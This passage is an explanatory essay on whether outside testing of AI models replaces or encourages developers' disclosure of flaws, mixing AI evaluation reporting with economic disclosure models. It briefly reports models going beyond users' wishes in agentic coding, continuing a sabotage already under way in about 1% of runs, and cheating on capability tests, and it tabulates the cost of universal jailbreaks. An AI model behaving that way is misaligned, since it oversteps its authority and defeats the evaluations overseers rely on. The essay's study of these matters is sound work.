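# Does outside discovery of AI model flaws replace or encourage disclosure by developers?

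## Who tests AI models, who publishes, and what the question means

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them before release and decide how much of what they found to publish. University researchers, nonprofit laboratories, government institutes, rival firms and hobbyists also test these models. All of them look for flaws, meaning unwanted behaviour in a model or weaknesses in its safeguards, such as bad mental health advice or a gap that lets a user get help with a weapon.

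Outside testing could lead AI developers to publish either less or more about their models' flaws. They may publish less because others will do the work or reveal the facts anyway. Outside discovery then substitutes for disclosure, or "crowds it out" in economists' terms. Developers may instead publish more, because staying silent about a flaw looks worse when outsiders are likely to reveal it. Outside discovery is then a complement to disclosure. No study appears to have measured the effect directly among AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from economic theory, laboratory experiments, financial markets, software security and a handful of recent AI cases.

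### What developers publish, and how much of it is choice

Developers usually report a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a document published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a long example, covers the model's answers to harmful requests, its resistance to manipulation, its skill at hacking and biology, and the findings of several outside evaluators. Some of the results are unflattering. In agentic coding tasks, where the model acts on its own over many steps, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely.

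Cards also change after publication. Within three weeks of releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added warnings that its alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model stays within its authorised limits) prove little about other settings.

A risk report uses test results to assess how dangerous a model is. Anthropic wrote one on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count that review among the first real audits in the field and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

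Most of this is voluntary, though some laws now require developers to report on certain risks. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York statutes only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, and omit harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Developers that must publish something still have considerable discretion over which tests to describe and in what detail. Brundage and colleagues also found that, as of December 2025, system cards often left out methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators. Readers could rarely tell whether a company had softened or withheld a bad result.

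Developers can have a good reason to withhold information. The safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card is a public summary of a fuller internal report, and OpenAI says it removed details an attacker could use. OpenAI showed some of its scenarios for novel biological threats only to selected outsiders. So when a card leaves something out, outside readers can't tell whether the developer was being careful or avoiding embarrassment.

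### Who does the testing

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by the tester's relationship to the developer. The scheme is part of a larger argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) that AI lags far behind software security in handling reports of flaws.

First-party evaluation is the developer's own. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for ways around its safeguards.

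In a second-party evaluation, an outside body tests a model under a contract or agreement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation, tested the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol this way to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. UK AISI could read the model's full written reasoning. It found no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage, but when testers placed the model in a task where sabotage had already begun, the model continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs.

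Third-party evaluators have no such tie. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and publicly ranked their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

People in the field use the term "third-party" loosely. OpenAI has applied it to tests by UK AISI and by Irregular, a security firm it calls a testing partner, but both would be second-party testers under Longpre and Appel's scheme. The difference matters because a second-party tester depends on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Some testing is also hard to classify as second-party or third-party. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, tested its safeguards again after a limited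 release had begun, and published its own account in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that its main aim is coverage, a view of everything harmful that a system might do. They argue that in-house teams fall short of this because the testers may know too much about the system, tend to sort harms by the company's own categories, and may be too much alike. One remedy is to invite the public. In autumn 2024, a US exercise open to any adult resident enrolled 457 people, who tried to make three models misbehave in everyday roles such as meal planner and travel adviser.

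A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works only for a particular request. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

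Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards on five test questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The offer covered one product, and bounty hunters had to apply. A bounty hunter therefore starts as a third party but moves closer to being a second party by accepting the company's terms. Longpre and Appel observe that many AI bounties pay only for security holes, which leaves out most of the behaviour that worries the public.

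### Three questions that often run together

Coverage overlap is the extent to which outsiders can find the same facts that the developer could disclose. It is large for resistance to jailbreaks, since anyone with an account can attempt one, but close to zero for some other facts. For example, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. Nobody without those conversations could produce that number. Outsiders also cannot examine release decisions or how the company handles models internally. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user. Still, outsiders may find flaws that the developer missed, since they may look where no employee thought to.

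A separate, causal question is whether outside discovery changes what developers choose to publish. Evidence about repairs is easily mistaken for an answer. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI credits its testing of GPT-5 and its persuasion benchmark with fixes at OpenAI and Google. When UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests in spring 2026, OpenAI released several updates, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. These are good outcomes, but they don't show that disclosure changed, because a company can fix a flaw without telling the public.

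The last question is whether the public is better off, which can have a different answer from the question about disclosure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer would publish eight findings if nobody else looked. Outsiders then publish five, and the developer cuts back to six, which is crowding out. If the outsiders' five include the two that the developer dropped and three that nobody had published before, the public ends up with eleven findings. If all five repeat what the developer still publishes, the public ends up with six. The developer cuts back equally in both cases, so whether the public gains or loses depends on how much the outsiders' findings overlap with the developer's.

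The number of findings does not measure safety either. Flaws often transfer from one company's model to another's, so publishing a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it can make people less safe for a while by helping attackers target several companies at once. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. A developer can also make people safer by fixing a flaw without disclosing it.

### Is outside search getting cheaper?

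Much of the interest in this subject rests on the premise that outsiders can now find flaws at a low search cost, meaning the time, money and legal risk involved in finding or checking a flaw. There are decent reasons to expect search cost to fall.

Testers no longer have to build all their own tools. Microsoft's red team released its toolkit, PyRIT, as open source, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). UK AISI opened its testing platform, Inspect, in 2024. In 2026 it added parts of its wider research stack, a tool for tracking what an AI agent did during a long test, and another that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In February 2026 it announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

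FAR.AI's leaderboard shows what automation can do. Its staff gathered publicly available jailbreaks, added some of their own and combined them by machine into roughly 1,500 attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast's write-up of an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. The results, next to UK AISI's measurements of expert time, look like this:

| Model | Type of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
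|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes of expert time | UK AISI |
| Another leading system, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours of expert time | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder, on UK AISI's test |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | All types tested | $58 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | Under $300 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
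| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | None found; estimated above $14,000 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

The dollar figures include the price of queries to the model for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, but not the salaries of the people who built it. FAR.AI also deliberately made the test easier on the models by leaving out attacks that adapt to each refusal. An expert would do better, and against some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Still, $58 is within almost anybody's budget, so the premise looks right for the weaker pair of models.

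It looks doubtful for the stronger pair, and the hours needed to break the systems support that doubt. UK AISI's roughly fortyfold rise compares two particular systems in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, and the earlier system was broken using a weakness that was already public. The rise is a real improvement at the top of the market but is little evidence about the average model. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

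It is also unclear whether the time needed to break safeguards kept rising after 2025. GPT-5.5's took six hours, compared with seven the year before, although the type of misuse differed. UK AISI then broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to launch, sometimes within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. The testers had extensive privileged access, so someone without it would presumably need longer.

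More capable models do not seem to be harder to break. Across the systems in one public attack competition, UK AISI found almost no relationship between capability and robustness (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into defence. Companies are continuing that work, and OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

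Other barriers apply to the person rather than the prompt. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it bans accounts as part of its defence against people who keep probing. In the logs, a researcher hunting for jailbreaks probably looks a lot like someone who means harm. OpenAI gives only vetted defenders access to its most sensitive capabilities. Terms of service add legal risk, since some forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a broad reading of either term would cover ordinary safety research.

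Some models are unavailable to most outside testers. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it kept the model from the public, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Nearly everyone else was unable to test Mythos for flaws at that point, at any price. UK AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

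Checking a developer's claim can be harder than finding a flaw, even when the developer cooperates, as it did with both UK AISI and METR. After OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the deployed system. METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but did not regard the result as robust because the model cheated on the tests so often.

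Outside search has become easy for poorly defended models and for facts that show up in a model's answers. It remains hard, and sometimes impossible, for the best-defended models and for anything that happens inside the company. Developers control much of this difficulty through what they spend on safeguards and whom they give access, which makes it harder to infer cause from correlation. A company that invests heavily in safeguards may also be the kind that publishes long system cards. If disclosure turned out to be fullest where outside search is hardest, it could look as if outside discovery replaces disclosure, even if the only reason for the pattern was that careful companies both protect their models well and disclose more.

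## Models in which an outsider may publish what the developer knows

Economic models hold the company fixed and vary only what outsiders find, which avoids the problem of comparing unlike developers. In the most relevant models, which come from economics and finance, the company is usually a listed firm and the outsider is a stock analyst. The same reasoning applies to any developer that can withhold a test result and any outsider who might publish it.

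### Unraveling, and why it often fails

These models start from an argument, which economists call unraveling, that a company cannot hide unfavorable information about its product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie on the label. If the label gives no number, the buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". So the seller does best to state the true number. This holds even though Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, which ought to make concealment easiest.

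The same logic would apply if ten developers had all run the same safety test and everyone knew they had. The developer with the best score would publish it to avoid being taken for average. That would lower the average score among the developers that hadn't published, so the next best would publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst score was left, with nothing to gain by publishing.

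Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data. He noted that the result depends on the buyer being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping that assumption by making the amount of data random and impossible to check, but did not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager who has no forecast cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell that manager from one who is hiding a forecast. Investors therefore treat silence as a mixture of bad news and no news, which lets managers with bad news pass for managers with no forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that this model has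 a single solution, in which the manager publishes every forecast above a disclosure threshold, the level at which a forecast is just good enough to be worth publishing, and withholds every forecast below it.

AI developers fit Dye's assumption fairly well. When a system card leaves out a test, readers often can't tell whether the result was embarrassing or nobody ran the test. How much a developer can hide depends on how plausible it is that nobody ran the test. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has a result. The developer then publishes only results above a threshold of 0.414, which is about 59% of the results it gets. If the audience thinks there is a 90% chance, the threshold drops to 0.240. At 100% it drops to zero, and unraveling leads the developer to publish everything.

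### Adding an outsider

*The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) adds to Dye's model an analyst who may discover the same fact as the manager and, if so, always publishes it truthfully. The analyst could equally be a journalist, a competitor or a regulator. The analyst's chance of discovering the fact can depend on whether the manager already has it. For example, an analyst is unlikely to learn the result of a clinical trial before the company does, but could easily be first with news about the wider market.

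Let p be the probability that the developer has a result. Let a be the probability that an outsider publishes the truth when the developer has a result, and b the probability that an outsider does so when the developer has none. If the outsider publishes, the audience learns the truth whatever the developer does. The developer's choice therefore matters only when the outsider publishes nothing, and the developer has to work out what the audience will believe if neither publishes.

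There are two ways for that to happen:

- The developer has no result and the outsider found nothing. This has probability (1−p)(1−b), and average quality in this case is ½.
- The developer has a result below its threshold x, and the outsider missed it. This has probability p(1−a)x, and average quality in this case is x/2.

The audience's best guess is the average of ½ and x/2, weighted by those probabilities. A developer whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing it and leaving the audience to guess, so the guess must equal x:

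x = [(1−p)(1−b)·½ + p(1−a)x·x/2] / [(1−p)(1−b) + p(1−a)x]

Writing R for p(1−a)/[(1−p)(1−b)] and tidying up gives

Rx² + 2x − 1 = 0.

R measures how suspicious silence is. It is the odds that the developer has a result, adjusted for the outsider having found nothing. A higher R means a lower threshold and more disclosure. With p = ½, the equation gives these results:

| Outsider | Threshold x | Share of its results the developer publishes | Chance the public learns the result from anyone | Audience's mean squared error |
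|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 59% | 29% | 0.057 |
| Finds half of what the developer has (a = ½, b = 0) | 0.449 | 55% | 39% | 0.051 |
| Finds half of what the developer lacks (a = 0, b = ½) | 0.366 | 63% | 57% | 0.033 |
| Finds half of everything (a = b = ½) | 0.414 | 59% | 65% | 0.029 |

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the true quality and the audience's guess. It would be 0.083 if nobody published anything.

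An outsider who finds what the developer already has crowds out disclosure. When this outsider publishes nothing, the audience infers that there was probably no result to find, so the developer's silence looks more innocent and the developer can hide more. Disclosure is crowded in when the outsider finds what the developer lacks. If the developer had no result, this outsider would quite likely have published one by now, so continued silence suggests that the developer is hiding something. An outsider equally good at both has no effect on the disclosure threshold.

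Frenkel and colleagues prove for general distributions that more outside coverage crowds out disclosure exactly when it raises the ratio (1−b)/(1−a), which is the outsider's chance of missing the fact when the developer lacks it divided by the chance of missing it when the developer has it. They think crowding out is the more common case, partly because data on stock analysts suggest so. They also describe two situations that produce it. In one, some of what analysts learn leaks from inside the firm, which can happen only if the firm knows it. In the other, the analyst and manager search independently, but sometimes there is nothing to discover. If the manager knows something, there was something to find, so the analyst is more likely to have found it too.

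### Why the public learns more either way

When more publishing by the outsider leads the developer to disclose more, the public gains from both. Frenkel and colleagues find that the public gains even when the developer responds by disclosing less.

The only results the developer stops publishing are those that were barely worth publishing. In the second row of the table, these are the results between 0.414 and 0.449. If one of them stays hidden, the audience guesses 0.449 and is wrong by at most 0.035. The outsider sometimes reveals a much worse result, such as 0.1, which the audience would otherwise have guessed to be 0.414. The developer would never publish very bad results, and the audience overestimates them the most, so the outsider removes the largest errors by publishing them.

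If the developer kept its old threshold of 0.414, the outsider would reduce the mean squared error by about 0.0067. Raising the threshold to 0.449 cancels only about 0.000004 of that reduction. In the general proof, a small change in the threshold has no first-order effect on accuracy, because the result at the threshold is exactly what the audience would have guessed anyway.

Frenkel and colleagues obtain the same answer for a second measure, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for a share, which widens when some traders know more than others. They do not show that every user of the information gains. With crowding out, some results become less likely to reach the public, so someone who cares mainly about those results can be worse off. Suppose a regulator has to act only when a model's score falls between 0.414 and 0.449. The regulator learns of every such score the developer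 has when there is no outsider, but of only half of them with the outsider from the second row. This matters for AI because safety policies often attach consequences to a particular level of capability. An outsider who improves the public's knowledge on average could still make it worse near that level, but only if the level lies in the narrow band of scores that the developer stopped publishing.

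### When being caught silent is costly

In the basic model, the developer loses nothing when an outsider publishes something it was hiding. This assumption seems too generous to the developer, so Frenkel and colleagues add a penalty, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, which the developer incurs when the outsider publishes and the developer has not. The penalty grows with the audience's belief that the developer had the information all along. The developer's threshold for disclosure becomes the audience's guess after silence minus a/(1−a) times the penalty.

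Even a modest penalty can turn crowding out into crowding in. In the earlier crowding-out case, with a = ½ and b = 0, the outsider finds only things the developer has, so every outside publication proves that the developer was silent on purpose, and the penalty is a fixed amount. A penalty of 0.1, on the same scale as quality, lowers the threshold from 0.449 to 0.352, well below the 0.414 that applies when there is no outsider. The break-even penalty, which brings the threshold down to 0.414, is about 0.036. If the difference between the worst and best possible results were worth $1 billion to the developer, the break-even penalty would be about $36 million.

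When an outsider's findings overlap more with the developer's, the developer's silence looks more innocent if the outsider publishes nothing, but guiltier if the outsider does publish. Frenkel and colleagues conclude that once there is a penalty, more overlap could increase or decrease disclosure overall.

They also argue that no penalty, however large, can produce full disclosure. As firms hide less, an analyst's report becomes weaker evidence that the firm was hiding anything, so the penalty shrinks towards zero. This argument holds only if analysts sometimes find facts that the firm doesn't know. If b is zero, an outside report always proves concealment and the penalty never shrinks. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 or more would then produce full disclosure.

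The penalty works only if the developer cannot anticipate the outsider's publication. A firm that knows an analyst is about to publish can publish first and avoid the penalty, so the model reduces to the version without one. Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes after a set time for repair, gives the developer that kind of warning. This keeps the flaw from attackers in the meantime, but it may weaken the developer's incentive to disclose flaws that nobody else has found.

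### Revealing a result, or only that one exists

An outsider might learn that a developer ran a test without learning the result. *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?* (Ebert and Schneider, 2017) shows that a manager discloses more if investors sometimes discover only that the manager knows something. The manager discloses less if investors sometimes discover what the manager knows, as in the crowding-out case above. Both results hold for a large set of distributions, but not all.

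The reason is that when investors discover the result a manager hid, they value the firm correctly, so a manager with a middling result loses nothing by having tried to hide it. When they discover only that the manager is hiding something, they assume the average of everything the manager might hide. That average includes terrible results, so a manager with a middling result would rather publish it.

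The difference is large in the uniform example with p = ½:

| What outsiders reveal half the time, when the developer has a result | Threshold | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.414 | 0.057 |
| The result | 0.449 | 0.051 |
| Only that there is a result | 0.303 | 0.051 |

If an outsider reveals that a result exists, the audience ends up almost exactly as well informed as if the outsider had revealed the result itself, because the developer then discloses it. This may be encouraging for AI. Outsiders often lack the access to reproduce a developer's internal tests, but it might be much easier to establish which tests the developer ran, for example through a public register of evaluations or a published commitment to run certain tests. If everybody knew that a test had taken place, the audience could treat silence about the result as bad news, as buyers do in Grossman's apple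 market.

### Two kinds of AI finding

None of these papers is about AI, and applying them takes some judgement about what outsiders can find.

Developers often already have a model's dangerous-capability scores at release. These scores measure how much the model could help with things like hacking or biological weapons. If the audience thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer has them, and an outsider finds half of what the developer has and nothing else, the threshold for publishing rises from 0.240 to 0.299, and the developer publishes 70% of its results instead of 76%. "Quality" here means safety, so the results it stops publishing are moderately worrying ones.

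That prediction depends on how the outsider gets the score. Leaks and joint testing before release give outsiders information mainly when the developer has it too, which is the crowding-out case. But if anyone can run a benchmark on the released model, an independent laboratory can run it just as well whether or not the developer did, so a and b are roughly equal and the threshold stays where it was. Independent benchmarking of public models should therefore discourage disclosure less than leaks do, at least in the version without a penalty.

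All these models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, but people may disagree about capability scores. A high hacking score may alarm regulators but attract customers, so a developer that cares more about customers may publish a result that these models predict it would hide.

Weaknesses that nobody knew about at release, such as a new jailbreak, look like the crowding-in case. The developer can't disclose a weakness it doesn't know about, so any extra disclosure must concern weaknesses it does know about. Suppose outsiders are good at finding what the developer missed, and months pass without a report. The audience then has less reason to think the developer is silent because it never looked, so a developer with a mediocre result does better to publish it.

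This works only if outsiders find flaws the developer missed more easily than flaws it already knows about. That may be true where developers fix the weaknesses they find, since an outsider can't rediscover a jailbreak that no longer works. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a skilled attacker would more easily find jailbreaks the developer doesn't know about, and if both kinds are equally easy to find, the threshold doesn't move. The model also has only one round of disclosure, whereas outsiders may find a jailbreak long after the system card comes out. Outside discovery could then affect the original card only if the developer anticipated it.

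The claim that outsiders' discovery of weaknesses unknown to the developer encourages disclosure (crowding in) seems less well supported than the claim that leaked or shared scores replace it (crowding out). The direct benefit of discovering such weaknesses is much more certain, because when outsiders publish them, the public learns something the developer could not have disclosed.

Neither effect applies to facts that outsiders cannot find, such as OpenAI's estimate of how often its model would break the harassment policy. For these facts, a and b are both close to zero, and the developer faces Dye's original problem, which has no outsider.

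### Outsiders who make mistakes or choose what to publish

Frenkel and colleagues assume that outsiders are always right and publish everything they find. A known bias does no harm, since readers can correct for it, but errors and selective publication are more serious.

If the analyst has only a rough version of the firm's information and the firm moves second, the firm has a different disclosure threshold for each possible report and another for no report. More coverage can raise some of these thresholds and lower others, so it may not make sense to ask whether coverage crowds disclosure in or out. Frenkel and colleagues show that more coverage still doesn't make prices less accurate if the analyst's chance of success is unrelated to what the firm knows. In other cases, they need further assumptions to show this, mainly that the public is sufficiently better informed after a report than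 without one.

In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), the market always receives a news item after the manager decides whether to disclose, but cannot tell whether the item is accurate or pure noise. The news may be real or fake if the manager is informed, but must be fake if the manager knows nothing, because there is then nothing to report.

A single disclosure threshold can no longer work. If managers published everything above 0.5, and the market saw a news item of 0.6 alongside a silent manager, it would conclude that the item was fake, because an informed manager with a 0.6 would have spoken. A fake item makes it more likely that the manager is uninformed rather than hiding a bad result, so the firm's price would rise. But then a manager whose true result was just above 0.5 would gain by staying silent, since an accurate news item would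 do the firm no harm. Managers instead use two thresholds. They hide everything below the lower one and publish everything above the upper one. Between the two they publish some of the time, and more often the better the result.

Even the lower threshold is higher than the threshold with no news, so news that may be fake crowds out disclosure. In the extreme case where news is always accurate when the manager is informed, the manager publishes only above-average results. In the uniform example, that means a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.414. Frenkel and colleagues do not determine whether the public ends up better informed, because the news also carries some information. An AI developer facing unreliable jailbreak reports would be in a similar position if the reports were more likely to be right about things the developer already knew.

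Selective publication is probably the larger problem for AI, since people who hunt for flaws tend to publish flaws, and a search that finds none makes a less interesting paper. The outsider who finds half of what the developer lacks lowered the threshold from 0.414 to 0.366. If that outsider publishes only results below 0.5, the threshold instead rises to 0.449, so the outsider crowds out disclosure rather than encouraging it. This happens because the audience must allow for the possibility that the outsider found a good result and didn't publish it, which makes silence look better. The public is still better off than with no outsider, but the mean squared error is 0.051, compared with 0.033 when the outsider publishes everything, so the public loses more than two-thirds of the benefit. If an outsider finds only what the developer already has, selective publication makes no difference, because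 the developer publishes the good results itself. Outsiders who want to encourage disclosure therefore have some reason to publish their failed attacks too, as FAR.AI did when its leaderboard listed two models for which it had found no universal jailbreak.

Audiences may also be less sophisticated than these models assume. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) studies audiences who only partly recognise silence as a sign of bad news and who also see a public signal related to what the sender knows. The more favourable the signal, the less the sender discloses, and the audience can end up knowing less than it would have without the signal. The loss is largest when the signal is moderately accurate, because it is then good enough to sway people but too noisy to replace what the sender stopped disclosing. This contradicts the result that outside information always helps, and Chen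 and Jin's laboratory experiment supports their predictions. A respectable score on a popular but rough public benchmark could plausibly have this effect by reassuring readers about a model whose developer has worse, unpublished results.

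## Models in which disclosing or hiding is costly

In most of the models so far, the outsider finds the same fact as the developer, and publishing it costs the developer nothing beyond the effect on its reputation. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) drops both assumptions. Each source in the model has its own evidence on a shared question and may face a cost for publishing or withholding it. Whether outside discovery discourages or encourages disclosure depends on which of the two costs more.

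A disclosure cost is what a developer loses by publishing a result, apart from any effect on its reputation for quality. Examples include legal review and giving away a trade secret. A concealment cost is what a developer loses by withholding a result. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Most developers face both kinds of cost, but only the difference matters in the model. If the disclosure cost is 0.15 and the concealment cost is 0.05, the net disclosure cost is 0.10.

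### What an outsider changes

Suppose an AI model is either safe or unsafe, and the audience doesn't know which. The developer wants the audience to assign a high probability to the model being safe. The developer may have a test result, which gives it a private estimate of that probability. If it publishes the result, the audience adopts the same estimate. The developer can also stay silent, but it can't lie, and as in Dye's model it can't prove that it has no result.

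If neither publishing nor hiding costs anything, an outsider with separate evidence has no effect on the developer's choice. At the disclosure threshold, the developer's result equals what the audience would infer from silence, so the two agree, and the developer has no reason to expect outside evidence to move the audience up or down. (This requires an audience that reads silence correctly, unlike the ones Chen and Jin studied.)

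That agreement no longer holds when hiding or publishing is costly. If hiding is costly, a developer at the threshold must gain enough from silence to offset the cost, so silence must leave the audience thinking better of the model than the developer does. If publishing is costly, silence must leave the audience thinking worse of the model than the developer does.

The next step comes from a theorem in an earlier paper, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*. People who disagree each expect new evidence to bring the other person round, because each expects the evidence to show what they already believe. In the simplest case, the developer expects the audience to end up at

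(1 − α) × the audience's current belief + α × the developer's belief,

where α is 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for conclusive evidence. The developer therefore expects outsiders to pull the audience towards what the developer privately believes.

For example, suppose the audience puts the probability at 0.5 after silence, and the outsider reveals the truth half the time.

- **Hiding costs 0.10.** A developer that privately believes 0.4 gains 0.10 in the audience's opinion by staying silent, which just covers the cost. The outsider cuts the expected gain to 0.05, so the developer discloses.
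- **Publishing costs 0.10.** A developer that privately believes 0.6 gains 0.10 by disclosing, which again just covers the cost. With the outsider, the audience would on average get to 0.55 anyway, so disclosing gains only 0.05, and the developer stays silent.

In the full model, the audience also interprets silence differently as the developer's behaviour changes. The table includes this effect and uses the earlier uniform example in which the developer has a result half the time.

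| Net cost | Threshold without outsider | Threshold with outsider | Share of its results the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding costs 0.10 | 0.318 | 0.228 | Rises from 68% to 77% |
| None | 0.414 | 0.414 | Stays at 59% |
| Publishing costs 0.10 | 0.518 | 0.628 | Falls from 48% to 37% |

Kartik and colleagues show that the crowding out in the last row occurs even when the outsider wants the audience to believe the opposite of what the developer wants, so it is not caused by free-riding, where the developer leaves the work to someone else. The results also extend to any number of outsiders, and to a developer that publishes first and knows that others will report later. That order fits system cards, which usually come out before most third-party testing.

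Both results assume that the developer values every rise in the audience's confidence equally, which may matter a good deal for AI. If the developer mainly fears that the audience will become almost certain its model is dangerous, both results can reverse. When hiding is costly, for instance, silence leaves the audience with more confidence than the truth would, and that advantage is worth more to the developer if outside evidence might push confidence close to zero. The outsider can then make silence more attractive. A developer that regulators might shut down could well have these priorities.

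### Can an extra source leave the audience worse off?

The audience always gains from another source when hiding is costly, because it gets both the new evidence and more disclosure from the developer, but it can lose when disclosing is costly.

Kartik and colleagues use an example to prove that adding a second source can leave the audience less well informed. The two sources want opposite things, as a developer and a critic might. The AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each source has an 80% chance of getting a result, and a result puts the probability that the model is safe at 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Publishing a result costs 0.36. A developer on its own publishes a result of 0.7, because publishing is worth 0.34 after the cost and silence is worth 0.307. When the critic is present, silence is worth at least 0.341, so the developer publishes only a result of 1. The critic publishes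 only a result of 0. The audience's mean squared error rises from 0.186 with the developer alone to 0.190 with both sources.

This could not happen in Frenkel and colleagues' basic model, because the audience would have guessed almost exactly the results that a developer stopped publishing. With a disclosure cost, a developer at the threshold has a result clearly better than the audience's guess, so the audience loses information if the developer hides it.

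The loss is usually small, though. Each hidden result adds to the audience's error the square of the gap between the result and the audience's guess, and that square is tiny unless the cost is large. In the example with the critic, publishing costs more than a third of the distance between certain danger and certain safety, yet the audience's error rises by only about 2%. In the last row of the table, the outsider cuts the error from 0.224 to 0.113, and the developer's reduced disclosure offsets less than 0.001 of that drop. An outsider can do harm, but one who finds out much at all will probably more than make up for what the developer stops disclosing.

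Cutting the cost of publishing for everyone could leave the audience knowing less. If the cost in the critic example rises from 0.36 to 0.38, one possible outcome is that the critic says nothing and the developer goes back to publishing a 0.7, which returns the error to 0.186. Cutting the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 could therefore increase the error.

### Separate evidence or the same fact

These results require the developer's and the outsider's evidence to be independent once the truth is fixed. An outside laboratory that designs its own attack on a model comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but a leaked test score doesn't, because it is the developer's own evidence.

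Kartik and colleagues also consider the case where both sources may hold the same fact and there are no costs. If both want the model to look safe, each discloses more than it would alone. The audience treats them as one source that is more likely to be informed, so silence from both is more suspicious. In the uniform example, if each has a 50% chance of knowing the fact, the threshold falls from 0.414 to 0.333. If the outsider wants the model to look dangerous, each discloses less, and the threshold rises to 0.5. A silent critic may be withholding good news, as flaw hunters do when they publish only flaws.

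When concealment is costly and the developer and outsider can discover the same fact, the outsider could either encourage or discourage disclosure by the developer. Most AI evidence probably falls between this case and fully independent evidence, since developers and outsiders often run different tests that pick up some of the same weaknesses. Kartik and colleagues think a general analysis of these intermediate cases is intractable.

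### Which costs AI developers face

Bad headlines count as a disclosure cost only to the extent that they penalise candour, because the model already includes the damage that bad news does to a developer's reputation for quality. For example, a developer that reports sabotage in 1% of test runs may get alarming coverage, while a rival with a worse AI model and a vaguer system card gets none.

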